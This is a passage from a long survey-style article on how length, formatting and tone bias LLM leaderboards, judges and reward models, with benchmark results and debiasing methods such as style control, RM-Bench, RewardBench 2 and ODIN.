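| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
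| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models had shared sixth place, but after the adjustment they ranged from fourth to eighteenth. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

Length had the largest coefficient, but controlling for Markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone. How far a model moves depends on how its style differs from its rivals' and how much voters care about each feature.

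### Current practice

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method for its own ratings. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated in April 2026, Arena promises that every change of method since July 2025 appears in a public log. As of 26 October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* had no entry removing style control from the text leaderboard.

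Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but offers no style-controlled rankings for code, images or video. In August 2025 it made the ranking without style control the default for search, after noticing that style affected votes differently in search.

The size of the length effect is less certain in smaller sets of votes. LMArena (2025) reported that its style coefficients were fairly stable over time. *RSI Arena* estimated the length coefficient separately for two stages of its voting and got 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559). Both intervals are wide and include LMSYS's original estimate of 0.249.

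In May 2026 Arena added two more terms, for votes from a new format that turns some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters in this format favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The preference for the left is a plain error, but the preference for the same company might reflect quality. LMArena had found in 2025 that Gemini models did better in long conversations when the earlier answers also came from Gemini models. If a model really does continue a conversation better when the earlier answers came from its own company's models, the second term removes a genuine advantage, although one that depends on which model happened to write those answers.

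### People's votes contain the same cues

The Arena coefficients describe human votes, so people's verdicts also vary with length and formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a strong relationship between length and win rate on another leaderboard, where users of a chat application occasionally compare two answers. The left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

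If an answer's side of the screen doesn't affect votes, the remaining 13% of votes were ties. An evaluator that always chose the longer answer would then agree with about 77% of the votes that weren't ties on such pairs, without reading either answer. Most pairs differ by much less than 2,000 tokens, so its accuracy over all votes would be lower.

Longer answers might have deserved most of their leaderboard wins, so a test of whether style misleads people needs answers with known faults. For *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models* (2025), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had a language model write deliberately flawed answers, then asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

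The result for short answers is debatable, because an answer that is too short may fail to help. Preferring a false answer to one with bad grammar is harder to justify, unless the factual error was trivial or the grammar made the answer hard to understand. Annotators may have missed the false statements, or noticed them and cared more about the writing. In either case, an evaluator trained to predict such ratings would learn to give polish more weight than accuracy.

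Style control adjusts the models' ratings but leaves the individual votes unchanged, so it does not solve this problem for meta-evaluation. The 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in July 2025 include the users' original votes. A reward model trained on those votes, or a judge tested on them, can still benefit from favoring longer responses. The data also include token and Markdown counts, so researchers can measure how well an evaluator would do using only those features and compare that with a real judge's score.

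A judge that agrees with human preferences may also do poorly on other measures of quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of LLM judges with concrete tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation between them. This does not show that human votes are wrong, because votes and factual tests measure different things. But a developer who needs accurate answers should not assume that a judge can identify them because it often agrees with human votes.

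### When the adjustment removes real quality

Suppose model A's answers are one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of votes. Using the Arena coefficient, style control subtracts 0.249 from A's log-odds of 0.405, which leaves an adjusted win rate of 54%. We can't tell from the votes alone whether this adjustment is right, because that depends on why voters preferred the longer answers. If voters simply like long answers, 54% is the right comparison of substance. If they prefer A because its extra sentences contain useful explanations, the right figure is 60%. If half of the length effect comes from useful content, it is 57%.

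The estimate of the length effect can also be biased. Because the regression gives every model its own strength, the length coefficient depends mainly on how votes between the same models change as their answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt. A model may write more on prompts where it has more to say. The regression then attributes some of the value of the extra content to a preference for length, and the adjustment takes too much away from models that usually write long answers. If models instead ramble when they don't know the answer, the coefficient will be too low.

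LMSYS acknowledges this limit with the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps could make an answer both longer and better. Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects length, which in turn affects the verdict. They want to estimate the part of the model's effect on the verdict that does not pass through length. A regression can do this correctly only if nothing unmeasured influences both an answer's length and the verdict on it, and the quality of the content might influence both.

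In Scale AI's regression, which controls for length, Markdown and loading time, answers that took longer to load were more likely to win. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a wait with careful thought, or that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. Models that reason before answering are slower, and on difficult prompts they did better than versions without extended reasoning. Controlling for loading time moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. If reasoning improved its answers, part of that drop could be a penalty for quality.

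Formatting can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for Markdown, because the version used in the test often returned plain text. The controlled ranking is helpful to a developer who will format the text anyway. Someone who reads the raw answers in a chat window will find the plain ones less convenient, so a ranking of the answers as displayed is more relevant to them.

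### What the regression leaves out

A regression can adjust only for the features its designers include, and Arena's original four did not cover tone. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to classify the tone of each conversation's answers, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When LMArena added tone and the number of emojis to the regression, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

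Meta had tuned that version of Maverick to appeal to human raters, according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena then added the publicly released version to the site, because the model people could download was not the one that had received the votes. The case shows how a developer can benefit from features that a style adjustment misses, whether or not the developer aims for them.

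Controlling for tone still leaves out other features of style, such as confidence, flattery and technical vocabulary. Like tone, each is hard to separate from content. A cheerful tone may win votes by itself, but stronger models may also happen to be more cheerful. LMArena gives the same caution about its own analysis. Regression is a poor defence against deliberate manipulation, since uninformative answers have obtained high win rates from automatic judges.

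More votes would make the coefficients more precise but wouldn't show what causes them. If longer answers usually contain more information, even a million votes could fit a preference for either length or information. To tell these apart, researchers need to vary length while holding the information constant, as controlled edits try to do. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown. Markdown is easier to test because a site can show the same words to some users with formatting and to others without it.

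## Benchmarks built so that the cue does not help

Style control adjusts a ranking after people have voted, but benchmark designers can deal with a cue earlier by choosing test pairs in which it doesn't help or points to the wrong answer. The labels must not depend on the cue either, so most of these benchmarks pair a clearly right answer with a clearly wrong one instead of asking people which they prefer.

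### Pairs in which the worse answer looks better

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other does not. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the answer that strays from the instruction tends to be more polished. The other 100 pairs, the natural set, come from existing preference data.

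The largest adversarial group, Neighbor, has 134 pairs. For each instruction, the researchers found a similar but different instruction in the same dataset. A weak model based on LLaMA 7B answered the original instruction. The competing answer is a stronger model's or a person's response to the similar instruction. The weak model's answer is better because it does what the user asked, but polish and the strength of the writer both favor the other one. In the remaining adversarial groups, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction for 92 pairs and directly wrote an attractive but unhelpful answer for 47, and the researchers wrote the last 46 pairs.

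They also removed easy pairs. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand. Two experts who labelled a sample of 60 adversarial pairs agreed on 57.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Chance is 50%, and the last column weights the four adversarial groups equally.

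| Evaluator | Natural | Neighbor | All adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simplest prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 70.0 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
| Reward model trained on preferences from language models | 68.0 | 17.9 | 31.1 |

An accuracy of 18% on 134 pairs is too far below chance to be the result of guessing. The second reward model must have responded to something that usually accompanied the wrong answer, but we can't tell from the score whether that was polish, length or some other trait of a stronger writer. The filtering step also contributed, because it kept pairs that ChatGPT got wrong. Any evaluator that makes the same mistakes as ChatGPT will therefore score low, whatever the cause of those mistakes.

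GPT-4's accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 80.8% to 76.6% when it had to explain its reasoning before choosing. Zeng and colleagues report that the explanations were often more biased towards the more polished answer.

### Every style against every other style

LLMBar mixes several cues together. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, varied two of them, length and Markdown formatting, separately from correctness. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each comes with a right and a wrong answer, in most cases both by GPT-4o, and each answer exists in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt:

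| Right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| With Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in hard pairs the wrong answer does. A program that always chose the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard pairs. It would average 50%, the same as guessing on every pair.

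The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored answers to the question of what happened to Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to the correct answer that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66.

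| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork had the highest average of the nearly 40 reward models tested. Its other scores show that it was not guessing on hard pairs, although its 46.6% accuracy there is close to chance. Its three accuracies are 2.09, 1.08 and −0.14 when converted to log-odds. The midpoint of the easy and hard figures, 0.98, roughly estimates how much correctness counts, and half the distance between them, 1.11, roughly estimates how much style counts. A more elaborate style therefore counted about as much as correctness in Skywork's scoring, and the two nearly cancelled out when they conflicted.

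Skywork's hard accuracy also varied widely around its average, depending on the subject. Its overall safety score was 95.7%, so it must have got at least 87% of the hard safety pairs right. Since the benchmark weights its four subjects equally, Skywork's hard accuracy on the other three averaged at most about 33%. Liu and colleagues report 28.4% for mathematics and 30.7% for code, which means that style usually outweighed correctness on those subjects.

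SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the right answer is the plainer one. It had the highest hard accuracy among the top 20 reward models, so a developer who looked only at hard accuracy would have chosen one that mildly prefers plain answers. A preference in either direction does not raise the average over all nine cells.

RM-Bench does not match length exactly within a style. In the general-knowledge prompts, wrong answers in the detailed style average 406 tokens and right ones 351, so a preference for length can lower accuracy even on normal pairs. The benchmark also covers only two cues. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred code without explanation, a preference that none of the nine comparisons was designed to detect.

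### Right and wrong answers from the same model

A benchmark can limit style differences without rewriting answers by pairing one model's right and wrong attempts at the same question. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and checked each attempt against a known solution or a set of software tests. They kept questions with at least one right and one wrong attempt, then paired the two. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because GPT-4o wrote every answer, recognising the author doesn't help an evaluator, and the two answers in a pair tend to have a similar style.

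The automatic checks rejected some correct answers just because of their format, so a judge could have picked out these "wrong" answers without checking the content. To prevent this shortcut, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini assess correctness separately and removed answers on which the two checks disagreed.

Judges see each pair in both orders and get credit only if they choose the right answer both times, or once with a tie. This makes chance hard to define. Without ties, a judge that guesses independently each time scores 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, and one that picks an answer at random and chooses it again in the other order scores 50%. Several judges trained for grading scored between 13% and 40%, which may reflect inconsistency rather than a preference for wrong answers. Reward models score each answer separately, so chance for them is 50%.

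GPT-4o scored 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3% when prompted to write their own answers first. Five reward models scored between 59% and 64%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest effort setting and got all 42 coding pairs right.

The design puts the model that wrote the answers at a disadvantage as a judge, because the questions are ones it sometimes gets wrong. When Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's accuracy changed much less, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's.

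JudgeBench also largely measures whether a judge can solve the problem. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions, close to its 56.6% as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both tasks. A low score may therefore come from weak mathematics rather than reliance on a shortcut. A high score does not show how the judge would behave on questions it cannot solve, where it has less to judge by besides style.

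Using a single writer does not remove every cue. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built pairs in much the same way for the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark, and included a baseline that scores answers only by length. It averaged 46% over five subjects, close to chance, but only 31% on the programming problems. If few answers were equally long, always choosing the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time. Of the 15 other evaluators compared, only the reward model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B did better, with 74%. That score alone can't show how much of the model's success came from recognising working code and how much from favouring shorter answers.

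### More wrong answers from more models

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, had several weaknesses that later designers tried to fix. According to Liu and colleagues, its better responses typically came from a strong model and its worse ones from a weak model, so an evaluator could score well by recognising the strong model's style. It also reused prompts from existing tests. Tan and colleagues found that the best reward models scored 97% on its mathematics and coding pairs, and suspected that these models had seen related data in training.

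RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model must score the right one highest, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The answers come from 20 models and some human writers, so recognising a model's writing is less useful than it would be with only one strong and one weak writer. It could still help if stronger models supplied more of the right answers.

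In the part of the benchmark on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same model. Otherwise a weak answer that obeyed the rule might be compared with an excellent one that broke it, and it would be unclear which was better. For factual questions, they compared sets of four answers from one model with sets from several. Neither version was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the two correlated at more than 0.85, so knowing which model wrote an answer probably matters little there.

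Another part, called Ties, uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scored "red" far higher than "green" would lose credit.

| Evaluator | Overall | Focus | Safety | Factual | Ties | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
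|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 96.2 | 93.3 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 62.8 | 42.5 |

The Focus part borrows LLMBar's idea of using wrong answers that respond to a slightly different question. But it does not use a weaker model to write the right answers, so the wrong answers have no built-in advantage in polish. Skywork's 98.4% on Focus therefore doesn't show that it would do equally well on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs.

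### Requests that each suit a different response

All the benchmarks so far have one best answer per prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead keeps the responses fixed and changes the request, much like the earlier test with changed prompts. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, differing in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. Each prompt then got four new requests, each written to suit one of the responses. For a question about what armed robbery is, one new request is for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal response. Another is for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a casual, wordy one.

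An evaluator that ignored the request would again get 50% of the pairs right, whatever cue it used. Its top choice would suit exactly one of the four requests, so it would pick the best of four 25% of the time.

Each request also has two paraphrases. Consistency is the share of cases in which an evaluator ranks the responses identically under all three phrasings.

| Evaluator | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
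|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

Zhou and Li tested 24 evaluators, and the highest scores were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on choosing the best of four responses. A small Qwen model that rated each response separately got 43.8% of pairs right. It did not necessarily prefer the worse responses, because equal ratings count as errors and language models often give several responses the same rating.

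Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led RewardBench 2 with 84.1% but picked the best of four responses only 46.6% of the time on RMGAP. Chance is the same on both benchmarks, so the model is much better at finding a correct answer than at finding one that suits the reader. The reward model that did best on pairs fell from 70% to 49% on the same responses when it had to pick one of four. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and some of that drop probably comes from the added candidates rather than harder questions.

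The models that wrote the requests were given all four responses and may have reused words from them, so an evaluator could match those words without judging the style. It is also unclear how close to 100% a good evaluator should get, because a request may sometimes suit two responses almost equally well, even though Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the items by hand.

### Challenge sets for translation

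Translation researchers build similar tests, which they call challenge sets. One of the largest, ACES, published in 2022 by Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each contains a source text, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The errors cover 68 phenomena, from changed characters to mistakes that require knowledge of the world to notice. A metric's score is

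τ = (pairs ordered correctly − pairs ordered wrongly) / all pairs ordered

Chance is therefore 0, and a score of 0.6 means that the metric ordered 80% of the pairs correctly.

Both translations have the same source, so a metric can't use the source's difficulty to tell them apart. Where the error is a small edit to a good translation, such as a changed number, the writer's style doesn't help either, and both versions may be equally fluent. A candidate-only sentinel would have little information for choosing between them. But a metric can catch some of these errors by comparing words with the reference, without understanding either text.

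Challenge sets at WMT25 exposed a more basic fault in some evaluators, which scored fluent text leniently even when it was unrelated to the source. Ordinary WMT data would rarely reveal this, because almost every translation in it is at least about the right subject. A fluent but irrelevant sentence is a clear test of whether an evaluator uses the source at all, because a metric given only the translation would have no basis for marking it down.

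### How much room the benchmarks have left

The table lists the highest scores mentioned above. They come from different years, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest for current models.

| Benchmark | Chance | Highest score | Evaluator | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 50% | 82.8% | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| RM-Bench, average | 50% | 70.1% | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 |
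| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's pairs | Depends on consistency | 80.9% | o3-mini | 2025 |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 84.1% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 |
| RMGAP, pairs | 50% | 70.0% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2026 |
| RMGAP, best of four | 25% | 49.3% | Qwen3-235B | 2026 |

Strong models have largely solved the mathematics and coding pairs of RewardBench, the coding pairs of JudgeBench, and the safety and Focus parts of RewardBench 2. They are getting close to solving JudgeBench as a whole. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues described earlier, Doubao-Seed-1.6 got 88% right over both sets of pairs.

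The LLMBar and RM-Bench scores are too old to show what current evaluators can do. On RewardBench 2, the second generation of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model scored 11 points higher than the first, so it may well do better on RM-Bench too. Researchers still use RM-Bench. *AdaJudge* (2026), for example, tests a new reward model on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. As of mid-2026, evaluators had the most room to improve on RMGAP, although the RMGAP paper did not test the leading closed models.

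### Whether a higher score leads to better models

A shortcut-resistant benchmark is most useful if it predicts which evaluators will improve developers' models. RewardBench 2 predicts this well for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The factual part of the benchmark predicted this quality best, while the Focus and Ties parts predicted it less well.

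The answers came from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Malik and colleagues had also tried stronger models, but so many of the stronger models' 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

The relationship is much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Across all 17, published RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.72 with the quality of the trained models. But three of the reward models were deliberately made bad by training them on reversed preference labels. Without those three, the correlation is −0.72 for both RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench scores. The positive correlation came from a few very bad models, as it did with the WMT systems discussed earlier.

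The negative correlation comes mainly from the mismatch mentioned earlier. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different model family than the model being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Among nine well-matched reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%, yet the models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Here, a benchmark could be used to identify a useless reward model but not to rank the adequate ones.

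Liu and colleagues tested RM-Bench on four reward models and the chatbots trained with them. RM-Bench scores correlated with the chatbots' performance on mathematics, coding and safety tests at 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). These p-values are consistent with 12 data points (four reward models on three kinds of task), which are not independent. They also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, and a different choice might have changed the result. Reward models with higher hard accuracy did produce chatbots that relied less on style, which is closer to what RM-Bench is meant to predict.

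PPE measured success more directly, using human votes. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each rate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model's ratings to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models.

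The best copy got a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, while the untrained original had 1178. Four of the nine reward models left the model no better or slightly worse. Two of those four, Nemotron-340B-Reward and the first Skywork Llama model, were among the three best on RM-Bench. RM-Bench may not be at fault, because Arena voters themselves favour longer answers. Training with a reward model that resisted style could improve the content of answers, yet those answers could still win fewer votes.

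PPE scores had an overall correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, whereas RewardBench scores correlated negatively. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of statistics and subjects, so the best results may be partly due to luck.

Of the statistics compared, a reward model's accuracy on individual human preferences best predicted the results of DPO training. How well it ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no relationship with those results. An evaluator can rank systems well by recognising strong ones, but that doesn't help in DPO here because every answer came from the same model. A reward model's performance on its weakest subjects also predicted the results better than its average performance, perhaps because training exploits its weaknesses.

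Part of the advantage of human preferences may come from shared cues. The preference data and the final votes both came from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model that favors long answers would do better on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlations with human-preference accuracy fell slightly, while the correlations with accuracy on verified answers did not change.

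### The cost of reversing a cue

Reversed pairs are not typical of real use. If a reward model has easy and hard accuracies *E* and *H*, and style favours the better answer in a share *q* of the pairs where styles differ, its accuracy on those pairs is

accuracy = q × E + (1 − q) × H

The first Skywork model's scores of 89.0% and 46.6% imply an accuracy of 81% if the better answer has the favoured style in 80% of pairs, and 55% if it does in only 20%. The 80% share may be realistic for ordinary chatbot answers. The 20% share becomes more relevant when developers train a model against the evaluator, because the model can learn to add the favoured style to bad answers. A developer who reports only hard accuracy will underestimate the evaluator's accuracy at the 80% share.

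An evaluator can also exploit a reversed test by learning the opposite preference. As an extreme example, the reward model that scored 17.9% on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs would score 82.1% if it reversed every choice. That is well above GPT-4 with the simplest prompt, yet the model would understand instructions no better. On the natural pairs, the reversal would lower its score from 68% to 32%, so including ordinary pairs exposes this strategy. RM-Bench's full grid also exposes it for length and Markdown, and RMGAP does so for every feature of the responses.

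Benchmarks that rely on a single writer need a separate check, because their design does not balance the remaining cues. The programming pairs in PPE had a strong length cue favouring short answers, which was barely visible in the overall length baseline of 46%. Benchmark designers could find such cues with little effort by running each simple baseline in both directions on every subject, since an evaluator can turn a score of 31% into 69% by inverting the cue.

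## What happens when evaluators are trained or instructed to ignore a cue

Controlled benchmarks measure how well an evaluator performs when a cue no longer helps. Researchers can also change the evaluator, by retraining it, adjusting its scores or giving it new instructions, and compare its accuracy before and after. The comparison needs both an ordinary test, where the cue tends to accompany the better response, and a controlled test, where it doesn't.

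- If ordinary accuracy falls and controlled accuracy rises, the cue had been carrying part of the ordinary score.
- If both rise, the cue had been getting in the way, or the change also taught the evaluator something about quality.
- If only the bias towards the named cue falls, another cue may have taken its place.

### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, or heads, and threw one away after training:

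1. The model gives each response a quality reward and a length reward. The sum of the two has to predict which response people preferred, through the usual Bradley-Terry formula.
2. An extra penalty pushes the quality reward's correlation with length towards 0 and the length reward's towards 1.
3. Another penalty keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different features of the text.
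4. Developers discard the length head and use only the quality reward to train a chatbot.

The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out preference data.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response better | Shorter response better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| ODIN, quality head only | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 |

The better response was the longer one in 66% of these pairs. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.9 points, but it would have risen from about 63.1% to 63.9% if the better response had been the longer one in only half of the pairs. Length had therefore contributed to the score, though apparently only about a point.

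That figure is probably too low, because ODIN removed only some of the preference for longer responses. The accuracies imply that the quality head still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, down from 78% for the standard model. Yet the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, probably because the training penalty measures correlation over a batch of responses to many prompts. A reward model can keep that correlation near zero and still score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher, just as a translation metric's ungrouped correlation can differ from its correlation within segments.

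Eight students compared chatbots trained with ODIN to chatbots trained on a standard reward plus a length penalty, with the two groups matched for average response length. The students preferred the ODIN versions at all three lengths tested.

Later methods have not always removed more of the correlation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method reduced the correlation only from 0.533 to 0.468, though this was the lowest value among the methods it compared. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate.

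### Subtracting length from the reward

A cheaper method leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output:

adjusted reward = reward − α × length

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares this penalty, at α = 0.001 per character, with two alternatives. One estimates by regression how much of the reward is due to length, then subtracts that amount. The other finds neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixes them at their median values.

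They tested all three on RM-Bench, where the more elaborate style belongs to the right answer in easy pairs and to the wrong answer in hard pairs.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Neurons | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
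| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The regression almost eliminated GRM's preference for elaborate answers, which had raised its score by about 17 points on easy pairs and lowered it by 21 on hard ones. Results on the normal pairs show that GRM's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones barely changed.

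The same regression overcorrected FsfairX, which now favours plain answers. A developer who looked only at hard pairs would see a 30-point improvement, but the average did not change.

Shinoda and colleagues present the neuron method as a way to avoid such trade-offs. On RM-Bench, however, the gap between easy and hard accuracy hardly changed for either model, so the method avoided the trade-offs mostly by leaving the bias in place.

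On RewardBench, the regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on pairs where the better response was longer and rose by 8 points on pairs where it was shorter. The published figures imply that the two kinds of pair were about equally common, so FsfairX's preference for longer responses had been lowering its overall accuracy on this test.

When chatbots were trained on the corrected rewards, the length penalty raised their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and lowered their ordinary win rate in all four combinations of reward model and chatbot. With GRM and Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, the ordinary rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, and answers became 28% shorter. The AlpacaEval judge favours long answers, so some drop in the ordinary rate is expected. But MT-Bench scores also fell in three of the four cases,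 so the penalty may have removed useful content as well.

A length penalty doesn't correct for wordy phrasing itself. *CoLD* (2025), a method for reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, therefore adds a small network that estimates how much of the reward comes from verbose style, and subtracts that amount. It also adds noise to the network's input so that the network can't learn to recognise good reasoning, because the reward for that would then be subtracted too.

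### Losing responses from other prompts

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that methods like ODIN generally deal with one bias, which researchers have to identify first. Robust reward model training, introduced by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, does not require a named cue. It adds new pairs to the training data:

1. Each prompt keeps its own preferred and rejected responses and borrows the two responses to each of two other prompts, chosen at random.
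2. When one of the prompt's own responses meets a borrowed one, its own response wins, even if people had rejected it and the borrowed one had won its original comparison.
3. When both responses are borrowed, the label is a tie, and the model learns to give each a 50% chance.

Suppose bold text is more common in the preferred responses in the original data. A reward model can then gain accuracy by choosing bold text without reading the prompt. In the new pairs, many losing responses are bold-text responses that were preferred in the original data, so the model can identify the right choice only by checking which response fits the prompt. The same applies to any cue that lies entirely in the responses.

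The method yields up to 14 new pairs for each original. Liu and colleagues sampled half of them and kept those on which a standard reward model was clearly off, which increased the training data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. They then tested the standard and robust models on RewardBench:

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
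| Robust | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

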